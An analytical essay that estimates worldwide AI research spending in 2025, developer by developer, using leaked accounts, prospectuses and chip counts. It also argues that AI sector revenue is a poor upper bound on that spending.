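Adding up every developer's research budget gives a world total without requiring a guess at any company's share of the industry. But few developers publish one, so most of the figures have to come from chip counts, a parent company's accounts or the losses of one division.

The figures below are for 2025, in US dollars. Each has a low, central and high value and a grade for its evidence: audited, leaked audited, press report or inferred. The low values are plausible estimates rather than guaranteed minimums, because guaranteed minimums would add up to far less than any likely total.

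### Counting only the final payer

One company's research expense is often another company's revenue. The $10.59 billion of research charges that Zitron found in OpenAI's accounts is part of OpenAI's research and development expense, and is also Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft spends some of it on chips, electricity and buildings for its data centres. Adding Microsoft's cost of running those data centres to OpenAI's research expense would count the same computing twice.

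Longer chains make the error bigger. Suppose a company that owns chips rents them to Microsoft for $4 million, and Microsoft rents them to OpenAI for $5 million. The two companies' sales add up to $9 million, but OpenAI got only $5 million of computing. The solution is to count only spending by the final payer, the company whose research uses the chips. OpenAI's $5 million already covers the costs and profits of everyone further up the chain.

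Adding up research expenses mostly follows this rule without adjustment, because cloud companies record the cost of serving customers as cost of revenue, not research. Adding cloud sales or chip purchases to the total would break the rule.

Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $111.1 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, Amazon $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft $31.4 billion by May 2033, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Spread evenly over each contract's term, these payments total about $31 billion a year. Rijo reports that the commitment to Google had grown to $121.3 billion by November.

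All three suppliers also invest in Anthropic, but its research spending should still be counted once. If Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends $10 billion on research using Google's chips, the total is $10 billion. Adding the investment would count the same money twice and give $20 billion. Some people dismiss this spending as circular because the cash returns to Google, but leaving it out would ignore the experiments it paid for.

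### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's research and development expense of $19.2 billion is both the central and the high figure, since nothing suggests that the accounts leave research out. The low figure is $15.7 billion, which excludes the $3.5 billion of computing for free users that OpenAI may have booked as research. The evidence is leaked but fairly strong. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter confirmed the leaked numbers to the Financial Times, though they did not provide a separate estimate.

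Anthropic's prospectus gives its total costs for 2025, but its research spending has to be partly inferred. Research compute cost about $4.4 billion. The best guide to pay is the first half of 2026, when personnel cost $3.15 billion, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. That was 39% of Anthropic's non-compute spending. The same share of the $5.3 billion in non-compute spending for 2025 gives $2.1 billion of pay. If researchers received 60% of that, as Sevilla and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, they cost about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic's research budget was about $5.7 billion.

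The low estimate for Anthropic is $4.1 billion, which the press reported for research compute alone. The high estimate is $7 billion, based on including all employees' pay and assuming that two-thirds of all the company's computing was for research.

Figures for these two companies also provide a rough way to estimate spending by developers that disclose less. OpenAI's 2025 research budget was about $11,000 per H100-equivalent it used at the end of the year. Anthropic's was about $4,800, using Epoch AI's chip count.

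Much of the difference is probably due to timing. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra, and $7.3 billion in the full year, so 40% of the spending came in the last three months. Many of the chips it had in December must have arrived late in the year, so it paid for them for only part of the year. OpenAI also grew quickly during 2025, but it gave its staff about $6 billion of shares, which raises its cost per chip.

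It isn't clear whether other developers are more like Anthropic or OpenAI, so the estimates for Meta and xAI use Anthropic's ratio for the low end, OpenAI's for the high end and the geometric mean of the two, about $7,300, for the middle.

### Google DeepMind and the problem of shared chips

Alphabet's research and development expense was about $61 billion in 2025, according to its annual accounts. That covers Search, YouTube, Android phones and Waymo's self-driving cars as well as Gemini, so an estimate of Alphabet's spending on frontier AI has to exclude most of it.

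Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models in a separate category for costs that don't belong to any one business. Epoch AI believes the $16.76 billion in this category was mostly DeepMind's research, but it also includes corporate costs such as finance and legal staff. Counting half of the total gives a low estimate of $8.4 billion, three-quarters a central estimate of $12.6 billion, and all of it a high estimate of $16.8 billion.

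The chip ratios lead to a similar estimate. DeepMind used about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which implies $7.6 billion at Anthropic's ratio and $17.4 billion at OpenAI's. This agreement is encouraging, but the range is so wide that a moderately wrong estimate would also fall within it.

Any such figure depends on how Google charges its laboratory for chips that several parts of the company share. Suppose a company owns 100 chips that each cost $10,000 a year, with $8,500 for depreciation and $1,500 for electricity. Its AI laboratory uses 40, its cloud customers use 40 and 20 are idle.

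| How the group charges its laboratory | Laboratory's computing cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity only, because the chips were spare | $60,000 |
| Full cost of the 40 chips it uses | $400,000 |
| Full cost plus half the cost of the idle chips | $500,000 |
| Market rent of $20,000 a chip | $800,000 |

The laboratory runs the same experiments in every row, but its budget is 13 times as high in the last row as in the first. Charging only for electricity understates the budget if the group bought some of the chips with the laboratory in mind. Market rent overstates it, because it includes a profit that the group pays to itself. Full cost is the fairest measure, and the cost of idle chips should be charged to whichever business the group was holding them for.

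The choice matters a great deal for a company of Google's size. The earlier estimate for Meta used a rental price of about $12,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At that price, the chips DeepMind had at the end of 2025, including those used to serve users, would cost $19 billion a year. If Google's own chips cost it less than half as much, the total would be under $9.5 billion. Google also rents chips to Anthropic and Meta, and under the final-payer rule the cost of their research on those chips counts toward their budgets instead of Google's.

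### Meta

Meta reported about $57 billion in research and development expense for 2025, but its annual accounts don't list frontier AI separately. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, lost about $19 billion that year, and most of that presumably went to research. That leaves roughly $38 billion for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, advertising and general-purpose AI together.

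Chips give a better estimate of how much of that went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier laboratory. The median estimate for the lab, about a million H100-equivalents, implies a budget between $4.8 billion and $11 billion, with a central value of $7.2 billion. The range widens to between about $4 billion and $14 billion if we also allow for Epoch AI's wide interval for Meta's chips.

The central figure could be too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, Meta shifted heavily towards frontier AI only late in 2025, so a count of chips in December probably overstates what the laboratory used in the spring. But Meta also offered top researchers enormous pay packages, which Anthropic's ratio of spending to chips would not capture.

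The boundary is also unclear at Meta. The systems that choose posts for Instagram are now large transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and an engineer who learns to train them at lower cost may also help the frontier team. Moving $5 billion between recommendation and frontier work would change the narrow total but not the middle total.

### xAI

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, before going public in June 2026. SpaceX's prospectus included the first audited figures on xAI's finances. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

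The segment's costs were higher than that, because it also had revenue. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and the segment presumably includes X's advertising sales and running costs. SpaceX argues that real-time access to posts on X makes Grok's answers more relevant. But X would need servers and moderators even without Grok, so only the extra cost of using its posts for AI should count.

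The chip ratios give $3 billion to $6.8 billion for xAI, with a central estimate of $4.5 billion. That is 70% of the segment's loss, which seems reasonable for a company with large research costs and few paying users. The estimate would be too low if X made a good profit in 2025, because that profit would have offset some of xAI's spending in the segment's results.

In the first quarter of 2026 the segment lost $2.5 billion, over 50% more than its quarterly average for 2025. It also had $7.72 billion of capital expenditure, which can't be added to the loss. Later losses will be harder to interpret because Anthropic's rent for xAI's computing, up to $15 billion a year, could turn the segment's loss into a profit without any cut in research. The rented chips should now be counted as part of Anthropic's spending.

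### ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, is private and publishes no accounts. According to press reports in January 2025, it planned to spend about $12 billion on AI infrastructure that year, or $3 billion a year when spread over four years. If research used half of that computing, and researchers cost about as much as the computing they used, ByteDance's research budget was around $3 billion. Each step is a guess, so the estimate ranges from $1 billion to $7 billion.

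Alibaba, a listed company, reported spending 57.2 billion yuan ($7.9 billion) on product development in the year to March 2025. It doesn't say how much of this went to Qwen, its family of general-purpose models, rather than to its shopping sites. If Qwen's share was 10%, 20% or 40%, Alibaba spent $0.8 billion, $1.6 billion or $3.2 billion on it.

DeepSeek's best-known figure, $5.6 million, is its own estimate of the cost of the final training run for its V3 model and excludes earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, guessed in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, or $400 million a year over four years. A research budget of $0.5 billion, with a range of $0.2 billion to $1 billion, is consistent with that.

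Tencent reported spending 70.7 billion yuan (about $9.8 billion) on research and development in 2024, but much of that goes to games, advertising and the messaging service WeChat. Its general-purpose models were also further behind the best models in 2025 than Alibaba's or DeepSeek's were, so it fits the middle definition better than the narrow one.

The central estimates for ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek add up to $5.1 billion, about a fifth of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent together. The gap in AI revenue is wider, with China's six leading AI firms earning only about a tenth as much as those two American companies, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. AI revenue is a poor guide to research budgets at ByteDance and Alibaba because both can also pay for research with income from advertising and shopping.

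Converting Chinese budgets into dollars is another problem, because the result depends on the exchange rate used. In 2025 a dollar traded for about 7.2 yuan, but wages and prices are lower in China, where about 3.5 yuan bought what a dollar bought in America. A budget of 720 million yuan is therefore $100 million at the market rate and about $206 million at the purchasing-power rate.

The purchasing-power rate is wrong for chips, which cost at least as much in China as elsewhere. If half of the 720 million yuan pays for staff and half for chips, converting the first half at the purchasing-power rate and the second at the market exchange rate gives about $153 million. This estimate is still rough, because the 3.5 figure reflects prices across the whole economy, and lower prices for services such as haircuts don't mean that top AI researchers earn proportionally less in Beijing than in California.

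Lower wages matter less for AI than for most research, because computing takes up so much of the budget. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, about a third of what it spent on research compute. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first six months, about two-fifths of what it spent on research compute. If three-quarters of the staff costs were for research, doubling that portion to allow for lower pay would raise MiniMax's research budget by 20% and Z.ai's by 23%. Both increases are small compared with the sevenfold range for ByteDance.

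A total of world spending should use market rates, because they show how much money companies spent. Someone comparing how much research the two countries get for their money should adjust the wages.

### The narrow total

DeepSeek and Alibaba count as frontier developers if Meta does, since their models were at least as good as Meta's for much of 2025. The case for ByteDance is less clear, but its budget is probably larger than either DeepSeek's or Alibaba's.

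| $ billion, 2025 | Low | Central | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | 19.2 | 19.2 | Leaked audited |
| Google DeepMind | 8.4 | 12.6 | 16.8 | Audited category, inferred share |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 | Inferred |
| Anthropic | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | Audited total, press and inferred split |
| xAI | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | Inferred, checked against audited loss |
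| ByteDance | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | Press report and inferred |
| Alibaba | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Audited total, inferred share |
| DeepSeek | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Inferred |
| **Total** | **37** | **54** | **75** | |

The central total is $54 billion, or $49 billion without the three Chinese companies. OpenAI's leaked accounts and Anthropic's prospectus support less than half of it.

The totals of $37 billion and $75 billion are less likely than the low or high figure in any single row, because all eight estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range would shrink to about $47 billion to $64 billion. But the figures for Meta and xAI rely on the same ratios, so the errors aren't fully independent, and a range of $40 billion to $70 billion is a fair compromise.

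OpenAI accounts for 35% of the central total. With its budget held at $19.2 billion, its share would be 26% if all the other developers were at their high figures and 47% if they were all at their low figures. Even 26% is well above the 10% that Hilton assumed for DeepMind in 2020, which is to be expected because the definition used here leaves out most of the industry.

The estimate may also miss a frontier developer that hardly anyone was watching. A company that trained a leading model would have needed many chips and wanted customers, which would have made it hard to overlook, so the estimate is unlikely to have missed a budget of $10 billion. It is much more likely to have missed budgets of a few hundred million dollars, but they would barely change the total.

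### Microsoft, Amazon and the other companies

The middle definition adds all other AI research. The evidence for this is much worse, because company accounts give only a total for all research, so the AI share is a guess.

Microsoft spent $32.5 billion on research and development in the year to June 2025. This doesn't include OpenAI's research. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but reports its share of OpenAI's losses on a separate line. Microsoft also trains its own models, but on a smaller scale. It said it trained MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025, on about 15,000 H100 chips. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $260 million to $390 million. Most of Microsoft's AI research must therefore be on something else, such as putting AI into Office and its programming tools.

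Amazon reports more than $100 billion a year under "technology and infrastructure". Using that figure would seriously overestimate its research spending, because it includes the cost of the servers and networks that run its cloud business. The final-payer rule is also easiest to break here. If Anthropic rents Amazon's chips for an experiment, Anthropic's budget includes the rent, and Amazon's figure may include depreciation on the same chips.

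A simple assumption for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft is that AI took 15%, 30% or 50% of the research budget that remains after removing the frontier laboratories and Reality Labs. The same percentages are reasonable for Tencent. For Amazon, 5%, 10% and 20% are more suitable because so much of the budget line isn't research. Nobody outside these companies can justify choosing 30% over 20% or 40%.

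Lists of developers also leave out thousands of start-ups. According to Crunchbase, AI companies that don't build general-purpose models raised about $127 billion in 2025. If they spend that money over three years and put 40% of it into research, their research spending is about $17 billion a year. A reasonable range is from half to double that figure, which also covers smaller model developers such as France's Mistral.

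Carmakers, banks, drug companies and chip designers do AI research too. The best starting point is the official US survey of business research, which recorded nearly $700 billion of research and development in 2022. It covers work in every field that companies perform in the United States, whoever pays for it. Subtracting roughly $200 billion for the largest technology companies leaves about $500 billion. If AI made up 1%, 3% or 8% of that, it came to $5 billion, $15 billion or $40 billion. These figures cover only the United States, and ChatGPT appeared just a month before the end of 2022, so the true amount for 2025 is more likely to be above the central figure than below it.

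### Governments and universities

Public spending is small by comparison. US agencies spent about $1.7 billion on AI research in the 2022 fiscal year and requested $1.8 billion for 2023, excluding military and classified work, according to Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index. The Defense Department separately requested $1.8 billion for AI for 2025, but that includes deploying systems, which the OECD wouldn't count as research. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes.

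China publishes no comparable total. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology provisionally estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, including $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for defence. The estimate is old, but it at least covers research.

Announcements of state investment funds are less useful. In January 2025 China set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8.3 billion. It will invest that money over several years by buying stakes in companies, so the spending will show up in the companies' own budgets. Adding the fund to the total would count the same money twice.

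Universities raise the same problem. American universities spent about $109 billion on research in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the official survey, and only around 3% of it went to computer science. A large part of that money came from federal agencies. If an agency gives a university $2 million to study machine learning, the federal budget and the university survey both record it, so adding them together would count $2 million of research twice. The agency is the final payer here, and the university contributes only what it adds from its own funds.

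Adding about $3.6 billion for the United States, $5 billion for China, $1 billion for the European Commission and an allowance for everyone else gives roughly $10 billion. The range is wide, from $5 billion to $20 billion, mainly because the Chinese figure is uncertain. Even the top of that range is about what OpenAI alone spent on research.

Public spending may matter more than its size suggests. Universities train most of the people developers later hire, and they publish results that any company can use for free. A spending total includes only what the research cost, not the value of these benefits.

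### The middle total

| $ billion, mostly 2025 | Low | Central | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow total | 37 | 54 | 75 | Mixed |
| Alphabet, other AI research | 7 | 14 | 24 | Audited total, inferred share |
| Meta, other AI research | 5 | 9 | 16 | Audited total, inferred share |
| Microsoft | 5 | 10 | 16 | Audited total, inferred share |
| Amazon | 5 | 10 | 20 | Audited total, inferred share |
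| Tencent | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | Audited total, inferred share |
| MiniMax and Z.ai | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Audited part-year, scaled up |
| Start-ups and smaller developers | 8 | 17 | 34 | Inferred from funding |
| Companies in other industries | 5 | 15 | 40 | Inferred from official survey |
| Governments and universities | 5 | 10 | 20 | Official figures, partly old |
| **Total** | **79** | **143** | **251** | |

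The middle total is about $143 billion, and OpenAI spent 13% of it. More than 60% of the total comes from outside the frontier developers, in rows that rely on a guess about what fraction of a larger figure was for AI. Lowering the central assumption about that fraction from 30% to 20% for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would reduce the total by $11 billion, more than the budget of Anthropic or xAI.

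The guesses also depend on what companies call AI. A bank whose fraud detection team used statistics in 2015 may now describe the same team as AI researchers. Relabelling affects the narrow total less, because training general-purpose models requires many chips, which people outside the company can count.

### The figures for 2026

A complete sum for 2026 isn't possible yet, but spending has grown sharply at the two developers with the best figures. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter at close to $40 billion annualised, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

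The annualised figure is a run rate and would overstate spending in 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic will spend about $28.7 billion on compute and infrastructure this year. If half to two-thirds of that goes to research, along with 60% of personnel costs at the first-half rate, the research budget would be $18 billion to $23 billion, three to four times the central figure for 2025.

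OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing, which implies $25 billion to $37.5 billion for research, not counting staff pay. Together the two companies would then spend between $43 billion and $60 billion on research in 2026, about as much as all eight frontier developers spent in 2025.

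## Sector revenue as an upper bound

Hilton gives no argument for using the AI sector's revenue as the ceiling on capabilities spending. The most natural one has three premises:

1. Companies pay for AI research out of their sales.
2. The AI sector, as the revenue figure defines it, includes everyone who does the research.
3. The sales fall in the same year as the research they pay for.

If all three are true, the world can't spend more on AI research than the sector earns. The argument works well for a mature industry, because a carmaker that spent more on research than it earned from cars would soon run out of money. But AI developers have for years spent more on research than they earned from AI.

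### Research that sales don't pay for

OpenAI's research and development expense in 2025 was $19.18 billion, 47% more than its revenue of $13.07 billion. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first three quarters of that year and had revenue of $53 million, according to Epoch AI.

Investors paid the difference. The following identity includes their money and holds for any company:

spending = revenue + new outside funding − increase in cash − payments to owners

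Outside funding means money from loans and newly issued shares, and payments to owners means dividends and share buybacks. Larkspur, the invented developer, had $100 million in revenue in 2025. It spent $80 million on chips and $170 million on staff, rented computing and other running costs. If it raised $200 million in outside funding and paid its owners nothing, its cash must have grown by $50 million, which is the $300 million it took in minus the $250 million it spent.

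Only money that reaches the company counts as funding. Current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares in October 2025, according to *OpenAI Revenue, Valuation, and Funding in 2026*, but the buyers' money went to the staff, so it paid for no research. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the company likewise gets nothing from shares that existing holders sell in its public offering. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the offering raised $81 billion. The new shares were worth at most $63 billion at the estimated price, so some of the $81 billion may have gone to existing holders.

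Adding OpenAI's revenue to the money it raised would overstate its spending in the first nine months of 2026 by more than $100 billion, because its cash grew by that much. OpenAI had a little under $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025, according to Zitron, and more than $130 billion by the end of September 2026, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

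The identity measures cash, which can differ a lot from the expenses in the accounts. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's cash burn (cash spending minus cash income) was $8.5 billion in 2025. Adding that to revenue gives cash spending of about $21.6 billion, but the accounts show costs of $34 billion. Share awards to staff and unpaid bills, such as the $3.64 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft, explain part of the gap. In the identity, share awards are best treated as another kind of outside funding.

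In a company's accounts, revenue exceeds research expense only if the operating loss is smaller than the costs other than research. OpenAI's revenue was below its research expense in 2025, when its operating loss was $20.9 billion and its other costs were $14.8 billion. This is probably still true. Landymore puts its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $13.5 billion, on revenue of $10 billion. For revenue to exceed research expense in that quarter, other costs would need to exceed 57% of total costs, up from 44% in 2025.

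A developer can go from failing the test to passing it within a year. In 2025, Anthropic's research budget, about $5.7 billion on the estimate used earlier, was larger than its $4.6 billion of revenue. Anthropic now passes easily. According to Sacra, its operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was only $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.3 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

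### Research paid for by advertising

The largest technology groups fund AI research mostly from sales of other products. Google sells more than $80 billion of advertising a quarter, or at least $320 billion a year, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.76 billion, about 5% of that annual figure, on the category containing most of DeepMind's research. A market total for AI software, hardware and services excludes this advertising revenue.

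DeepMind, the laboratory on which Hilton bases the lower bound, gets all its revenue from other Alphabet companies. Hilton's upper bound therefore doesn't include the sales that fund DeepMind.

A large corporate group can also increase its research spending without increasing its revenue. If it earns $100 billion from advertising, spends $60 billion on running the business and pays $20 billion to shareholders, it can double a $20 billion research budget by cancelling the shareholder payment.

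Cloud profits work in much the same way, but are harder to classify. Epoch AI lists cloud services and advertising among the ways that China's leading AI firms make money from their models indirectly. A customer who moves to Alibaba's cloud to use its Qwen models may spend mostly on ordinary storage, and whether to count that spending as AI revenue is a matter of judgement.

Universities, government agencies, banks and carmakers do AI research without selling AI. They spent about $25 billion on it in 2025, based on the central estimates in the middle total.

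### Sales that arrive after the research

A developer has to pay for a model's development before it can earn revenue from it. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In the four months before GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5, OpenAI earned about $6 billion from all its products, of which about $2 billion remained after computing costs. That gross profit covered less than half of the earlier research spending.

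The delay matters most when sales are growing quickly. OpenAI's revenue in 2026 will probably be about $35 billion. The company started the year at an annualised $20 billion and reported $6.7 billion for the second quarter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter, and the latest annualised figure implies about $12.5 billion for the fourth.

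| OpenAI, $ billion | Research expense | Revenue, same year | Revenue, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| 2025 | 19.2 | 13.1 | about 35 |

OpenAI's research spending was well above its revenue in both years, but only 55% to 60% of the following year's revenue. The following year's revenue would have worked as a ceiling for OpenAI, but nobody could have known that in advance, and it depends on revenue continuing to grow. Landymore reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed between the end of September and the end of November 2026. Blake reports projections that OpenAI will spend about $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030.

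### Where the $340 billion came from

Hilton's figure almost certainly comes from an August 2021 press release by IDC, a market-research firm, which forecast worldwide AI revenues of $341.8 billion for that year.

Most of the revenue came from ordinary business software. Software made up 88% of the total, or about $300 billion, and nearly half of that came from applications, such as programs for managing customer relationships. Services came to about $23 billion and hardware to about $17 billion.

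IDC (2022) raised the 2021 figure to $383.3 billion and explained that it counted programs as AI software even if they would still work without their AI. Programs that depended on AI made up only 12.9% of the AI software market, or about $44 billion. Adding all the hardware and services brings this to about $87 billion, less than a quarter of the published total.

IDC had also apparently changed its definition shortly before Hilton's figure came out, roughly doubling its estimate of the 2020 market. *AI Sales Closing In on $500 Billion*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, gives an earlier IDC estimate of $156.5 billion for 2020. But IDC's 2021 release reported 15.2% growth, which implies about $297 billion for 2020, and its 2022 release implies about $318 billion.

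### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Gartner, another market-research firm, publishes the largest current totals. In May, Gartner (2026) put worldwide AI spending at $1.76 trillion for 2025 and $2.60 trillion for 2026. It raised its forecasts again in November, and the Chinese technology news site IT之家 gives the new 2026 total as $2.75 trillion (*Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元*, 2026).

Recent worldwide totals from IDC are harder to find. *IDC AI Research*, a secondary source, cites an August 2025 forecast of $1.3 trillion for 2029, with growth of 31.9% a year. If that growth rate starts from 2025, the forecast implies about $430 billion for 2025 and $570 billion for 2026. IDC has a separate forecast for infrastructure alone, which is $487 billion for 2026 according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog.

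| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May 2026 | 1,765 | 2,596 | Services, software, models and infrastructure, including devices |
| Gartner, as printed by IT之家, November 2026 | | 2,746 | The same, with a separate line for AI agents and assistants |
| IDC spending guide, August 2025 (derived) | 430 | 570 | In 2022, only software that depends on AI, plus hardware and services |
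| IDC infrastructure forecast | | 487 | Infrastructure only |

Most of the difference between the two firms' estimates comes from infrastructure. Gartner puts 2026 infrastructure spending at $1,563 billion, more than three times IDC's figure. But Gartner's line for AI servers, $528 billion, is close to IDC's whole infrastructure forecast. The other trillion dollars or so covers devices, chips, networking and rented computing. IDC (2026) expects infrastructure spending to reach only about $1 trillion by 2029.

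Replacing Hilton's $340 billion with Gartner's $1,765 billion would change what the ceiling measures, because infrastructure makes up 55% of Gartner's 2025 total, whereas hardware was 5% of IDC's 2021 total. Without infrastructure and services, Gartner's 2025 total is $353 billion, which is close to Hilton's ceiling. Gartner defines AI spending so broadly that it accounts for about 43% of the $6.37 trillion that Gartner (2026) expected the world to spend on all information technology this year.

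### How AI spending differs from AI revenue

Every sale is spending for the buyer and revenue for the seller, so "spending" and "revenue" can describe the same number. IDC's 2021 release used "spend" in its headline and "revenues" in its text. But the words mean different things when the biggest buyers are themselves part of the sector. When Microsoft buys chips for a data centre, Gartner's total for AI spending rises, but Microsoft has not earned anything from them yet and may take years to recover the cost. John-David Lovelock, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, said in May that technology companies and the owners of large data centres had driven most AI spending so far.

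Total sector revenue isn't independent of the research spending it is supposed to limit. Gartner (2025) assumed that companies would keep investing in data centres and named venture capital as another source of growth. If investors put more money into AI, both research spending and the upper bound rise.

Gartner also raised its figure for 2025 spending from nearly $1.5 trillion in September of that year to $1.76 trillion eight months later. The increase of more than $260 billion is nearly twice the central estimate of $143 billion for spending on all AI research in 2025.

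### Counting the same sale more than once

Suppose customers pay $100 for an app that runs on a developer's model.

| Company | Revenue | Pays to the next company | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Developer | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $40 | $25 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| **Total** | **$225** | **$125** | **$100** |

The four companies record $225 of revenue, although customers pay only $100. If the app maker bought the developer, recorded revenue would fall to $165, but customers would still pay $100. The amounts each company keeps add up to $100 in either case.

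Double counting happens on a large scale. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, so the two companies together recorded about $30 billion of revenue, while OpenAI's customers paid $13 billion. Dina reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year came from two customers. Reuters, which reviewed the draft filing, did not name them. If they are software companies that build Claude into their own products, about $1 billion of Anthropic's sales is counted again in theirs.

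Double counting makes an upper bound less precise, but also less likely to fall below actual spending. Suppose investors give the developer in the example another $50, which it spends on computing for research. The cloud company's revenue rises by $50, and if it spends the same fraction of its revenue on chips as before, the chip maker's rises by $31.25. Customers still pay $100, but total recorded revenue rises from $225 to $306.25, so it now includes research that investors funded. If the developer had spent the $50 on researchers' salaries instead, recorded revenue would have stayed at $225.

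Removing the double counting therefore brings back the original problem. If customers pay $100 and investors are willing to provide another $200, research spending can exceed $100.

### $70 billion or $50 billion

A dispute in 2026 showed how much one reporting choice can change a developer's reported revenue. In September, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), for the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

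Both figures were for the same business. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company for $100, the developer can record the full $100 as *gross* revenue and treat the cloud company's cut as an expense, or record only the part it receives as *net* revenue. Under American accounting rules, the choice depends on whether the developer is the principal, meaning the company that controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the service, or only an agent. Anthropic reports gross revenue, and OpenAI reports net revenue for some partner sales. OpenAI had produced the $70 billion figure so that investors could compare it directly with Anthropic.

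Switching methods would change Anthropic's revenue much less. Reuters found that Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of the sales made through them, and that those sales were half of its revenue in 2025. Net reporting would therefore lower its revenue by about 8%, within the range of 6% to 10% in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI's figure rose by 40% under the gross method, presumably because its partners keep a much larger share. For example, if OpenAI received a fifth of its partners' sales, those sales would be $25 billion a year, and OpenAI would already be counting $5 billion of them.

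The gross method adds the same amount to revenue and to costs, so it raises the upper bound without changing the loss or the research budget. The $20 billion difference is slightly more than OpenAI spent on research in 2025.

Neither number is a year's actual sales, either. According to Landymore, OpenAI bases its annualised revenue on active subscriptions and a projection of customers' usage. Actual revenue for 2026 will be closer to $35 billion, and OpenAI's research computing will cost $25 billion to $37.5 billion before researchers' pay. Actual revenue may therefore be too low to serve as an upper bound on OpenAI's research spending, even though the $70 billion figure appears high enough.

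### A ceiling that is too low and one that is too high

The narrowest upper bound counts only developers' revenue from their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025, which was less than OpenAI's research expense alone and about a third of the estimated $54 billion in spending by all frontier developers.

Market-research categories that sound relevant fail in the same way. Gartner's 2025 figure for AI models was $15.5 billion, less than the two companies' combined revenue, so it must leave out some of what they sell. Its latest figure for 2026, $28 billion, is less than Anthropic earned in nine months. Gartner (2026) also forecast that customers would spend $19 billion this year on rented AI computing for training, which is less than OpenAI's research computing alone should cost.

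Gartner's full total for 2025 is high enough to be a safe upper bound, but it is 92 times OpenAI's research expense and 12 times the central estimate for all AI research. It would exceed the true figure even if the central estimate were too low by a factor of ten, so it can't help anyone choose between estimates of $80 billion and $250 billion.

A company's revenue is an upper bound on its research spending if its operating loss is smaller than its non-research costs. This includes profitable groups such as Alphabet, as long as the bound counts all their sales, not just AI sales. A bound for the whole sector must also include public budgets and the money investors supplied during the year, minus whatever companies kept as cash. It should use recorded results for that year instead of forecasts or run rates.

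For companies that publish accounts, total research expense gives a much tighter upper bound than sales. Alphabet's was about $61 billion in 2025 and Meta's about $57 billion, and neither company's AI research expense can exceed its total. Adding OpenAI's research expense of $19.2 billion and all of Anthropic's operating costs, $12.6 billion, gives an upper bound of about $150 billion for the four companies, a little over three times the central estimate of what their frontier laboratories spent.

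## Chips and data centres as a check on the total

Listed companies report their capital expenditure every quarter, so these figures are much easier to find than research budgets. Newspapers often call the whole amount "AI spending". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five companies will put up to $828 billion into capital expenditure in 2026, under a headline that calls it an AI spending spree. The upper figure is almost six times the $143 billion estimated earlier for all AI research in 2025.

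The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. The number of chips in the world is still a check on estimates of research spending, because research requires chips.

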